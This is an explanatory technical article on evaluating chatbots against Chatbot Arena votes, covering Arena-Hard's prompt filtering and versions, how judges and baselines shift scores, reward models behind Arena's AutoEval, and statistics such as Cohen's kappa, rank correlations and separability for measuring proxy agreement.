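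The last step fits a Bradley–Terry model and converts the result back into a win rate against the baseline. Since every comparison involves the baseline, the basic fit returns each model's weighted win rate. The fit becomes useful when style control adds terms to it. A bootstrap of 100 rounds gives the confidence interval. Claude 3 Opus, for example, scored 60.4% ± 2.5.

Li and colleagues put the cost of evaluating a model at $20, or two cents a judgment, though the April post said $25. Judging has become much cheaper since then. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents software for running several of these benchmarks with any judge. It reports a cost per thousand judgments of $1.14 for Gemini 3.1 Flash with Arena-Hard's instructions, and 25 cents for the open model Gemma 4 31B with shorter instructions.

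### Why hard prompts help, and what is lost without the others

On an easy prompt, two good models both answer well and the judge's choice is nearly random. Such prompts pull every win rate towards 50%. Suppose the stronger of two models wins 70% of hard prompts and 50% of easy ones. If 60% of the prompts are easy, it wins 58% overall. By the formula for votes, detecting a 58% win rate takes about 300 comparisons, compared with about 50 for a 70% win rate.

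Li and colleagues tested this by sampling 50 prompts at each quality score from 0 to 7. For all three pairs of models they tried, the stronger model's lead generally grew with the score. They also compared Arena-Hard with two sets of 500 random arena prompts, judging each prompt only once. Arena-Hard separated somewhat more of the model pairs (80.5%, against 74.7% and 76.3% for the random sets), and its ranking of the models was much closer to the arena's. One possible explanation is that easy prompts give a judge little to compare except style.

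The filter removes most arena prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo classified only 18% of them as meeting six or more criteria. Arena-Hard also takes two prompts from each topic regardless of popularity, so a topic raised by thousands of visitors counts no more than one raised by a few dozen. A model that is tedious in casual conversation or bad at simple factual questions would lose little on Arena-Hard but could lose many votes on the arena.

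Leaving out longer conversations matters less for predicting votes, since most arena votes follow a single exchange. But it means developers can't tell from the results whether a model keeps track of earlier messages, which MT-Bench's follow-up questions tested.

The loss of other languages is more serious. A separate benchmark, m-Arena-Hard, contains the prompts machine-translated into 23 languages, and Lushtaku and colleagues ran several small models on it. On the English prompts of the 2025 version, the open model Olmo 3 7B won 13% of comparisons and Tiny Aya Global won 2%. On the Ukrainian prompts, they won 3% and 4%, respectively. The baselines differed, but that alone can hardly explain why one model's win rate fell while the other's rose. Translated prompts also can't show what Ukrainian speakers would have asked.

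### The 2025 version

The original set was becoming less able to separate the top models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists results for 72 models on a scale from 0 to 1, and the third, fourth and fifth highest scores are within 0.002 of one another. That is far less than the likely error with 500 prompts.

Version 2.0, from spring 2025, has 500 hard prompts, about half coding and half mathematics, and 250 creative writing prompts. The baseline for the hard prompts is o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025. The baseline for creative writing is Gemini 2.0 Flash, presumably because a model built for mathematics and code is a poor standard for judging fiction. The official judge is Gemini 2.5, with GPT-4.1 as an alternative.

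The official scores also use style control, which adjusts for answer length and the density of headings, bold text and lists. Li and colleagues had tested this on the original set by giving Llama 3.1 70B different instructions about style. Without style control, asking for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. With it, the detailed version scored 39.8, below the ordinary version's 41.7. A version told to use as much formatting as possible scored 44.9 without style control, about the same as the ordinary version, but only 34.9 with it. Either the formatting had been hiding worse answers or style control lowered the score too much.

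Lushtaku and colleagues ran the same models on both versions, with Gemma 4 31B as the judge and their own scoring method:

| Model | Win rate, original | Win rate, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 81% | 50% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 53% | 15% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 24% | 4% |
| Apertus 8B | 13% | 2% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 7% | 1% |

Version 2.0 is much harder than the original and separates weak models less well. The original separates Apertus from EuroLLM, but their intervals overlap on version 2.0. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports a similar cluster near zero. Ten of the models it tested on version 2.0 scored between 1.9 and 11.2, and three of them scored exactly 4.9.

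Nobody seems to have published version 2.0 scores for the models that led Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026, so whether version 2.0 can still separate them is partly guesswork. Its baseline is probably too weak. If Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, can match the baseline, the leading models must beat it in a large majority of comparisons, and their win rates bunch together near 100%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, detecting a given small gap between two models takes about three times as many judgments when each beats the baseline 91% of the time as when each beats it half the time.

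The best recent evidence is about a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini. Yorke (2026) ran the hard prompts of version 2.0 three times on the same day in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, using the same judge and the same answers from the model each time. Against 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th. Its score moved by only about a point, but several models ranked near it were within two points.

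The leaders are probably even harder to tell apart. Claude 3 Opus's interval of ± 2.5 percentage points on the original set equals about ± 18 points of Arena score, and neighbouring models in the arena's top fifteen were on average 2.4 points apart. A judge can produce wider gaps between models than voters do. In 2024 Arena-Hard separated slightly more pairs of models than the arena did, with 1,000 judgments per model against more than 10,000 votes. But the gaps would have to be many times wider to rank the late-2026 leaders.

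Version 2.0 of Arena-Hard should still be able to show whether one model is much better than another. Lushtaku and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 models ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model scored higher than the next smaller one, and their intervals did not overlap.

In 2024 LMSYS told readers to "expect frequent new benchmarks", but in May 2026 LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page still listed the dataset's last update as 1 May 2025. The prompts had been public for about a year by May 2026, long enough that they could have entered newer models' training data.

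### What the baseline, the judge and the filter do to a score

A win rate means little unless the baseline is named. A stronger baseline lowers every model's score, and a baseline measures models of about its own strength most precisely. If the baseline gets a prompt badly wrong, almost every model beats it on that prompt, so the prompt hardly helps to separate them.

Scoring two new models against a fixed baseline compares them only indirectly. The one that beats the baseline more often may still lose to the other in a direct comparison, because judges can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Lushtaku and colleagues instead compare a new model with many models from past arena battles. A developer with two checkpoints can also compare them directly, which could need as few as a quarter of the judgments that a separate baseline would.

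Changing the judge can change the order of the models as well as their scores. LMSYS ran the original benchmark with two different judges:

| Model | Score, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Score, Claude 3 Opus as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | 78.0 | 76.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.4 | 71.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 37.9 | 30.6 |
| Yi 34B | 23.1 | 46.6 |

Yi 34B, an open Chinese model, went from 15 points behind the June version of GPT-4 to 16 points ahead. Self-preference can't explain that change, though it may have helped the Claude models. LMSYS noticed that Claude tended not to call an answer "significantly better" and treated errors in code and mathematics as minor. Because strong verdicts count three times, a lenient judge helps models that make serious mistakes.

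The judge's instructions also affect the results. When Yorke had GPT-4.1 return only a verdict, without reasoning or writing its own answer first, ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts and GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by about four points. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the score by only 0.2 points, though it changed the outcome on 38% of prompts. Yorke chose a closely matched pair of models, so these changes are probably larger than usual. Even so, two scores labelled "Arena-Hard v2.0" can't safely be compared if Gemini judged one and GPT-4.1 judged the other. Old scores may also become impossible to reproduce when a company retires the model that judged them.

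The choice of prompts determines which skills count. Half of version 2.0's hard prompts are mathematics and the rest are code, so a model that is strong in both will do better there than with ordinary visitors. Which model filters the prompts seems to matter less. When Li and colleagues rebuilt the original set with Llama 3 70B in place of GPT-4 Turbo, the new set separated 84% of the pairs among ten models. The original separated 89%, and two random sets separated 69% and 64%.

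## Reward models trained on votes

Training on arena votes adjusts a reward model's scores until they predict which answers voters chose. An LLM judge like Arena-Hard's instead works from written instructions, usually without any data on how arena visitors vote.

### How a vote trains the model

Developers usually start with an ordinary language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. To learn from a battle, the model scores the two answers separately. If the scores are r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that the voter chose A is

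p = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) is again 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with strengths e^(r_A) and e^(r_B). The arena fits one strength per model, but a reward model computes one for each answer from its text. It can therefore score answers from a model that nobody has voted on.

Each vote carries a penalty, −ln(p) if the voter chose A and −ln(1 − p) if the voter chose B. The computer adjusts the reward model's internal weights to make the total penalty as small as possible. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, so that p is 0.69:

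| Vote | Ideal value of p | Penalty | Effect on the gap between the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 1 | 0.37 | Widens it, with force 0.31 |
| B is better | 0 | 1.17 | Narrows it, with force 0.69 |
| Tie | 0.5 | 0.77 | Narrows it, with force 0.19 |

The strength of a vote's push on the scores equals the distance between p and its target value, so a surprising vote changes the scores more than an expected one. Here, a tie counts as half a win for each answer, so the penalty is smallest when the scores are equal. One vote changes the model's weights only slightly, but every score depends on the same weights, so a vote on one answer also shifts the scores of similar answers.

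With half-wins, the model can't tell a pair that everyone calls a tie from a pair that divides voters evenly. Arena says that reward models need to treat ties explicitly, though it doesn't give its formula. One option is a 1970 extension of the Bradley–Terry model by the statistician Roger Davidson, which Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, use to analyse votes on advertisements in chatbot answers. It gives a tie its own probability:

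P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

Here a and b are the two strengths, and ν reflects how readily people declare ties. If ν is 1, the scores in the example give A a 47% chance of winning, B 21% and a tie 32%.

Voters only compare answers to the same prompt, so the reward model's scores are only comparable within a prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt wouldn't change the model's predictions of how people vote. A sonnet with a score of 3 isn't necessarily better than a bug fix with a score of 2.

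Scoring answers separately also prevents the reward model from favouring an answer because of its position, since the model processes only one answer at a time. If 100 models have answered a prompt, 100 scores are enough to predict the winner of each of the 4,950 possible pairs.

### AutoEval's four steps

AutoEval, which Arena (2026) launched on 30 July, uses a reward model to rate a new model in four steps:

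1. It samples real prompts from live battles, together with an answer that another model gave to each.
2. It has the new model answer the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference into a probability, which Arena calls a soft vote. With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the first answer gets 0.69 of a win.
4. Arena combines the new model's soft votes with human votes for the other models and computes Arena scores in the usual way.

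The whole process takes less than an hour. The leaderboard labels the result "AutoEval", and Arena updates it once enough people have voted.

Arena can also draw all the prompts from one field, which should be especially useful for small categories such as Expert.

Soft votes are less noisy than human votes. In an even match, human votes are zeros and ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If soft votes had a standard deviation of 0.2, Arena would need only about a sixth as many for the same precision. However, this precision only measures how close the score is to the one the reward model would give over many more prompts. If the reward model overrates the new model's style, adding prompts narrows the confidence interval without correcting the score.

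The last step also requires accurate probabilities, not just correct predictions of the winners. Suppose a new model would win 60% of decisive votes against its opponents, and a quarter of all votes are ties. If ties count as half-wins, its win rate among voters would be 57.5%, which corresponds to an Arena score 53 points above those opponents. A reward model trained only on decisive votes would predict a 60% win rate, which corresponds to 70 points. The new model's score would be about 18 points too high, even if the reward model predicted decisive votes perfectly.

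### Arena's test

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on votes cast through April 2026, used it to score models released later, and compared those scores with the scores from human votes. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, was above 0.98. Most AutoEval scores were well inside the confidence intervals of the human scores.

Arena also tested AutoEval on pairs drawn from more than 40 models. AutoEval ranked the two models in the right order more than 90% of the time when the true gap between them exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15. Arena considers models within 5 points of each other indistinguishable even by human votes.

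These figures allow a rough estimate of AutoEval's error. If it orders two new models correctly 90% of the time when they are 10 points apart, and its errors follow a bell curve, its typical error in the gap is about 8 points, or about 5.5 points per model. A rating based on human votes reaches that precision after about 4,000 votes, which would take about 11 days to collect at the traffic estimated earlier. By the same calculation, AutoEval would order two models correctly 74% of the time when they are 5 points apart and 60% of the time when they are 2 points apart.

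The real error could be smaller, because the human scores in the test had errors too. If both models' scores have intervals of ±10 points, the votes put models 10 points apart in the wrong order about 8% of the time. The real error could also be larger if the 90% is an average over all pairs more than 10 points apart. In that case, all the mistakes came from pairs 10 to 15 points apart, and the success rate for those pairs was below 90%.

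Leading models are often closer together than that. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the leaderboard by the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed the top ten text models in early September within 15 points of one another. Only 10 of the 45 pairs were more than 10 points apart. A rank correlation of 0.98 across all models is therefore compatible with many errors in ranking the top ones.

Arena suggests using AutoEval to choose the most promising models from a large pool before testing them with voters. The results support that use well, but they don't show that AutoEval can identify the best model on release day.

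### Reasons for caution

Arena tested its own product, and it benefits if developers trust a quick score because it earns its revenue from evaluations. The date cutoff was a sensible precaution, but it may not have kept the tested models out of the training data. Some models released in May could already have received votes in April under code names, and Arena doesn't say in its description whether it removed those votes.

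Outsiders can't easily check this, because most of the votes aren't public. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) relies on two public releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 votes, a small fraction of the millions behind AutoEval. Anyone can train a reward model on the public votes, but its accuracy wouldn't reveal much about the accuracy of Arena's model.

Voters' preferences also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses arena votes to study rising standards. Many models on the site are fixed versions that people judge over many months, so the models can't be why verdicts change. If voters only become harder to please, a reward model's rankings may stay accurate, since they depend only on comparisons. A change in what voters like is a greater danger. For example, a reward model trained when people liked heavily formatted answers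 would overrate a model that still writes them after voters have tired of them.

Arena describes human preferences as "a moving target" and says it needs both old votes, for breadth, and recent ones, to follow trends. The mix of votes changed once during its test, on 12 May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. These chats have longer and harder prompts and more coding. AutoEval still matched the rankings, which is encouraging, but Arena had been collecting such votes since March and may have trained the reward model on some of them. The test also covered three months at most, which is too short to show how quickly a reward model goes out of date.

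A new model may also write answers unlike any in the training data. The reward model will still score them, but there are no votes on similar answers to correct those scores. Many new releases are updates of models already on the site, so AutoEval can do well in a test on 40 of them even if it fails on the rare model with a very different style, whose score people would be most curious about.

The best check would be to compare each model's first AutoEval score with its score after several thousand votes. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, or any outside test of AutoEval. Arena's changelog entries from the launch to 26 October 2026 contain no mention of AutoEval or of any score that votes later corrected. Arena publishes a dataset of past leaderboards with the date of each entry. If it includes the AutoEval scores, anyone could make the comparison.

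A related experiment suggests that the confidence intervals on automated scores can be too narrow. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) took 20 models from the public arena data and treated each in turn as new. It estimated that model's score from an LLM judge's verdicts on its battles, using human votes only for the other 19 models. Accurate 95% confidence intervals would have contained the score from human votes for about 19 of the 20 models. The actual intervals did so for only 14, and those from an alternative method for 15. AutoEval uses a reward model instead of an LLM judge and may do better, but it also has to convert automated verdicts into a score on a human scale.

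Arena trained its reward model for images on more than 3 million comparisons and tested it on MMRB2, a benchmark from Meta. The model beat the next-best model of its type by more than 9 points. Arena ran this test too, but it did not write the questions.

### Trained models and prompted judges

Arena says its text reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than leading LLM judges, and names GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini 3. It is unclear whether this is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. If a judge agreed with voters 65% of the time, the reward model would reach 70–72% if the gain is relative and 73–75% if it is in percentage points. The comparison is also dated, since OpenAI released GPT-5 almost a year before AutoEval launched, and newer judges may have narrowed the gap.

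In 2024, prompted judges were slightly ahead of reward models. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, tested both on 16,038 arena votes between 20 models. Angelopoulos, now Arena's chief executive, was a co-author, so this evidence isn't fully independent of the company either. On hard prompts, excluding ties, the best single judge, GPT-4o, agreed with voters 67.7% of the time, and the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, agreed 66.6% of the time. NaiveVerbosityModel, a simple baseline that presumably just picks the longer answer, reached 59.8% and beat five of the trained reward models.

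Training on preferences therefore doesn't guarantee an advantage. Arena attributes its own gain to the amount of data from real users. It argues that an LLM judge struggles to choose between two strong models' answers to a hard prompt because neither is clearly better. Votes can teach a reward model which qualities people tend to favour in such cases. That explanation is plausible, but Arena hasn't shown how accuracy grows with the number of votes.

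In LLMAdBench (September 2026), Ai and colleagues, who are outside Arena, placed an advertisement at one of four points in a chatbot's answer and asked people to compare the versions. They collected 18,576 judgments on questions such as which version read more smoothly and which people preferred overall. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on some of the judgments and tested it on conversations left out of its training. The model predicted whether people chose the first version, the second or a tie, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

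| Judge | Correct, ads marked as sponsored | Correct, ads unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Best of eight leading models, untrained | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |

The trained model also beat a majority vote of all eight untrained judges. A vote among judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and seven of these eight made the same one. When an advertisement wasn't marked as sponsored, people liked it best late in the answer, but those seven judges preferred it at the very end.

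This shows that a modest number of human judgments can train a small model to predict preferences that much stronger models fail to predict. AutoEval's task is much harder, because it requires predicting votes on any prompt and any two answers. The trained model chose between versions instead of scoring each one, and every comparison was about where to put an advertisement. It was still wrong almost half the time.

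### The same reward models as teachers

Developers also train chatbots to imitate answers that reward models pick. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested nine reward models this way. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers paired it with one of the other 15, which served as the rejected answer. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's choices, using direct preference optimization, which makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

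The nine copies and three unaltered models were on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, and visitors cast 12,190 votes. The unaltered Llama 3.1 8B scored 1,178.

| Reward model | Agreement with voters, hard prompts | Rank correlation, hard prompts | Arena score of the trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1,216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1,209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1,204 |
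| Llama-3-OffsetBias | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1,200 |
| ArmoRM | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1,189 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1,176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1,173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1,173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1,172 |

Training with the best reward model raised Llama's score by 38 points, but four of the nine trained copies scored slightly below the original. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's agreement with voters on individual battles best predicted these results, while its rank correlation predicted almost nothing. The clearest example is Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, which had the highest rank correlation of the nine reward models but the lowest agreement on individual battles, and training on its choices didn't help.

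A reward model can rank 20 different models well by picking up broad differences between them. Choosing the best of 16 answers from the same model requires much finer distinctions. Comparing two checkpoints of one model may be closer to choosing among those 16 answers, since the checkpoints are likely to give similar answers. AutoEval's high rank correlation is therefore weaker evidence that a reward model can compare checkpoints than that it can rate new models on a leaderboard.

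The experiment was small, with one starting model and one training method. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 for their best measures. With only nine reward models, that correlation has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95.

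## How agreement between a proxy and the votes is measured

Researchers measure a proxy's agreement with the votes at two levels. Verdict-level agreement is how often the proxy picks the same answer as the human voter across individual battles. Ranking-level agreement is how closely the proxy's ranking of models matches the ranking from votes. A claim of "90% agreement" could refer to either.

### Agreement on single battles

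Raw agreement is the share of battles in which the proxy and the voter gave the same verdict. It depends heavily on how ties are counted. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 66% of comparisons when a tie counted as a third possible verdict, and on 85% of those in which both picked a winner. Random guessing would give 33% and 50%, respectively.

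Leaving out ties hides how often a judge fails to pick a winner. On about 3,000 arena votes from 2023, an early version of Claude agreed with voters 84% of the time when ties were excluded, close to GPT-4's 87%. With ties included, Claude's agreement fell to 53% and GPT-4's to 64%. Claude changed its verdict more often than GPT-4 when the two answers swapped places, and the researchers counted these reversals as ties.

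Raw agreement also depends on which models are paired. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Any competent judge will therefore have a high agreement rate when most battles are between unequal models, and two judges' rates are comparable only if both judged the same battles.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

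Here o is the observed agreement, and e is the agreement we would expect if the proxy and the voters each kept their usual mix of verdicts but chose independently of each other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a new model wins 80% of its battles and a judge picks it every time. Raw agreement and chance agreement, e, are both 80%, so kappa is 0. If the analyst instead labels the verdicts "left" and "right" rather than "new model" and "old model", e falls to 50%, because each model appears on the left half the time, and kappa rises to 0.6. Both calculations are correct, but only labelling by model shows that the judge picks the better model without distinguishing the battles it wins from those it loses.

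Kappa is also sensitive to ties. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and report that 85% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance, their explanation for the gap, accounts for only a small part of it. If three verdicts are equally common, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because their raw agreement leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while their kappa seems to include them. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement on all three verdicts, almost the same as GPT-4's 66% in 2023.

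*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) treats ties differently. Han and Kim had five models re-judge 4,000 arena battles. They kept only battles in which the voter chose a winner, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. One judge tied 22% of the time, so its kappa could not have exceeded 0.64 even if all its other verdicts had matched the votes.

### The ceiling set by human disagreement

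People disagree with one another, so no proxy can match every vote. If 80% of people would prefer answer A, the best a judge can do is pick A, which matches a random voter 80% of the time. Two random voters agree in only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by siding with the majority. This happened on MT-Bench, where GPT-4's 85% agreement with experts was higher than the experts' 81% agreement with one another. The actual upper limit for a judge is how often an individual agrees with the majority, which was 90%. Even that is probably a little high, since each expert's own vote seems to have counted towards the majority.

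The arena collects one vote per battle, so its data can't show how often a second voter would have agreed. When graduate students re-judged 160 battles for LMSYS, they agreed with the original voters 73–83% of the time and with each other 79–90% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the voters 76% of the time, about as often as the students did. But GPT-4 Turbo was in every battle, and the voters preferred it in 76–81% of them, so a judge that always picked it would have agreed with the voters about as often.

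### Agreement on the ranking

Most tests compare rankings with one of two correlations. Spearman's ρ uses the difference d between a model's two ranks, squares it, and adds up the squares for all n models:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n³ − n)

Kendall's τ looks at pairs of models instead. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Both coefficients run from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. Kendall's is easier to interpret, because a τ of 0.80 means that 90% of pairs are in the same order. Some studies report Pearson's r, which compares the scores themselves. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) points out that some models affect Pearson's r more than others, depending on the size of their scores.

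Rank correlations make a proxy look better than it is when its mistakes are at the top of the ranking. Suppose a proxy reverses the top three models and ranks the rest correctly. The first and third models are each two places off, so the sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) is 8, and three pairs are in the wrong order.

| Number of models | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 | 0.952 | 0.867 |
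| 20 | 0.994 | 0.968 |
| 40 | 0.999 | 0.992 |

The proxy makes the same mistake in every row by ranking the wrong model first, even when its correlation with the votes is 0.999.

Adding weak models to a test raises the correlation for the same reason. If a proxy orders five leading models at random, its correlation with the votes will average zero. If the test also includes fifteen weaker models, and the proxy ranks them perfectly and all below the leaders, Spearman's ρ will average 0.985, even though the order of the five leaders is still random. With 40 models, a proxy could reverse the order of the top eight and still have a ρ of 0.984, about the figure Arena reports for AutoEval.

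One remedy is to calculate Kendall's τ only for pairs of models with close scores. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, include a pair only if the two models' Arena scores differ by less than a chosen limit and their confidence intervals don't overlap. The second condition removes pairs whose order is uncertain even from the votes. For one judge, τ was about 0.25 lower on pairs of models within roughly 40 points of each other than on all pairs.

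With few models, the correlation changes in large steps. Han and Kim ranked nine models, so each pair in the wrong order lowered τ by 0.056. Four more such pairs would lower a judge's τ from 0.89 to 0.67.

### Measures that take uncertainty into account

A rank correlation treats a one-point lead the same as a hundred-point lead. Li and colleagues used three other measures for Arena-Hard, all of which account for confidence intervals.

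Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. Suppose three models score 60, 57 and 50, each ± 2. The intervals of the top two overlap, but neither overlaps the third model's, so separability is two out of three. This standard is stricter than an ordinary test at the 5% level, since for intervals of equal width it requires a gap about 1.4 times as large. But separability is calculated without human votes, so a judge that always chose the longer answer could separate nearly every pair and still put many of them in the wrong order.

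Agreement with confidence compares the proxy's ranking of models with the ranking from the arena's votes. Each pair of models that the arena separates scores +1 if the proxy separates it in the same order, −1 if the proxy separates it in the opposite order, and 0 if the proxy can't separate it. The result is the average of these scores. Suppose the arena separates eight of the ten pairs formed by five models. If the proxy puts six of those eight in the same order, puts one in the opposite order and can't separate the other, it scores (6 − 1)/8, or 62.5%.

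The two descriptions of this measure differ on pairs that the arena can't separate. Li and colleagues count them as zeros in their paper, which would lower the score in the example to 50%. LMSYS leaves them out in its April 2024 post about Arena-Hard. The published results fit only the post's definition. The arena separated 85.8% of the pairs in the test, so the maximum possible score under the paper's definition would be 85.8%, but Li and colleagues report 90.9% for Arena-Hard.

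That 90.9% is not the share of pairs in the right order. A proxy scores 90% if it gets 90 pairs right and can't separate 10, but also if it gets 95 right and 5 confidently wrong. MT-Bench shows how much indecision alone can cost. Its Spearman correlation with the arena was 0.90, but its agreement with confidence was only 26.6%. It separated just 43 pairs, and the score implies that it had nearly all of those in the right order. (The paper's text gives 22.6% for the agreement, which is actually MT-Bench's separability.)

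The pair-rank Brier score measures how well a benchmark predicts which of two models ranks higher in the arena. The bootstrap gives a probability that model A will outscore model B, and the Brier score is the average squared difference between that probability and the arena result, coded as 1 if A is ahead and 0 if B is ahead. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| Forecast that A is better | Penalty if the arena has A ahead | Penalty if the arena has B ahead |
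|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Arena-Hard scored 0.069, MT-Bench 0.09 and AlpacaEval 0.11. AlpacaEval had a slightly higher rank correlation than MT-Bench but was more often confidently wrong. For comparison, LMSYS forecast the full ranking from 20,000 randomly drawn arena votes, and that forecast scored 0.08.

The Brier score still combines different kinds of failure. Over 190 pairs of models, a benchmark that always gives 100% probability to its pick and is wrong on 13 pairs scores 0.068. A benchmark that picks the right model in every pair but gives it only 74% probability gets the same score. The Brier score also treats the arena's order as certain, even for models that the votes don't clearly separate.

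### Random and systematic errors

A proxy that is often wrong about single battles can still rank models correctly, as long as its errors are random. Suppose A wins 55% of its battles with B, and a judge reverses the voter's choice at random in 30% of them. The judge picks A in 70% of the battles A won and 30% of those B won:

0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.52

A is still ahead. By the earlier formula, detecting the smaller lead takes about 4,900 judgments instead of 780, but automated judgments are cheap.

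Suppose another judge agrees with voters in 90% of battles, and all its errors favour B, perhaps because B's answers are longer. Out of 100 battles, it gives B ten that voters gave to A. A's wins fall from 55 to 45, so the judge ranks B first.

| | Agreement with voters | A's share of wins | Gap in Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | – | 55% | A leads by 35 |
| Judge with random errors | 70% | 52% | A leads by 14 |
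| Judge biased towards B | 90% | 45% | B leads by 35 |

More judgments make the random judge's ranking more reliable, but they only make the biased judge's wrong ranking look more certain. The random judge's errors still pull every win rate towards 50%, which preserves the order of the models but shrinks the differences between their scores.

Two studies show both effects in real data. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants that talk with their users, found only moderate agreement (weighted kappa 0.51) between a judge and people on whether a dialogue was coherent. The judge still put 84.3% of the system pairs that people's ratings clearly separated in the right order. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used 4,676 arena battles to test the confidence intervals from a single judge. As the sample grew,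 the intervals contained the true value less often because they narrowed around the wrong number. Intervals that also allowed for differences between judges and between wordings of the instructions did not have this problem.

A rank correlation can't show which kind of error a proxy makes. Han and Kim simulated judges that agreed with the votes as often as the real judges did but made purely random errors. Every real judge's τ fell within the simulated range, although other measurements showed that the real judges favoured particular developers. A better check is to compare each model's win rate under the judge with its win rate under the voters. Random errors should lower the win rates of strong models and raise those of weak ones by a predictable amount, so the judge is probably biased for or against any model that departs from this pattern.

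### Reading Arena-Hard's figures

The published figures below differ widely, although all of them are for the original set of 500 prompts and the same 20 models.

| Figure | Measure | Judge | Human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89.1% | Agreement with confidence (April post) | GPT-4 Turbo | All English votes |
| 90.9% | Agreement with confidence (paper) | GPT-4 Turbo | All English votes |
| 66.7% | Agreement with confidence | Claude 3 Opus | All English votes |
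| 93.2% | Spearman | GPT-4 Turbo | All English votes |
| 80.0% | Kendall | GPT-4 Turbo | All English votes |
| 98.6% | Agreement with confidence, and also Spearman | GPT-4 Turbo | English hard prompts, style control on both sides |

The difference between 89.1% and 90.9% is hardly meaningful. The post and the paper describe the same models, judge and human ranking, and the difference would arise if about three pairs changed from "can't separate" to "agrees", which could happen just from running the bootstrap again.

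The 93.2% and 80.0% describe the same two rankings, which differ on the order of 19 of 190 model pairs. Neither figure is a good measure of agreement on closely matched models. A proxy that sorted 20 models into the correct four tiers of five, then ordered each tier at random, would average a Spearman correlation of 0.94 and a Kendall correlation of 0.79, almost the same as Arena-Hard's. The correlations therefore can't rule out that Arena-Hard's order within tiers was random, though they don't show that it was.

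The paper's abstract calls the 98.6% a correlation with "human preference rankings". Only the body explains that reaching it required two changes. Li and colleagues replaced the ranking from all English votes with one from votes on hard prompts, and they applied style control to both the votes and the judge's verdicts. The number of pairs in the wrong order fell from 19 to 6, and the votes couldn't separate most of those six.

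Much of the improvement comes from changing the human ranking. Without any style control, Arena-Hard already reached 98.6% agreement with confidence and a Spearman correlation of 96.7% on the hard-prompt votes. Applying style control to the votes but not to the judge gave 94.4% agreement and a correlation of 94.9%.

Comparing hard prompts with hard prompts is reasonable, since it tests the judge without penalising the benchmark for leaving out easy questions. But the 93.2% is more relevant to a developer who wants to predict a model's place on the main leaderboard. The results also depend on which models are included. When the comparison was limited to ten of the 20 models, agreement with confidence fell to 88.4%, while the Spearman correlation rose to 96.4%.

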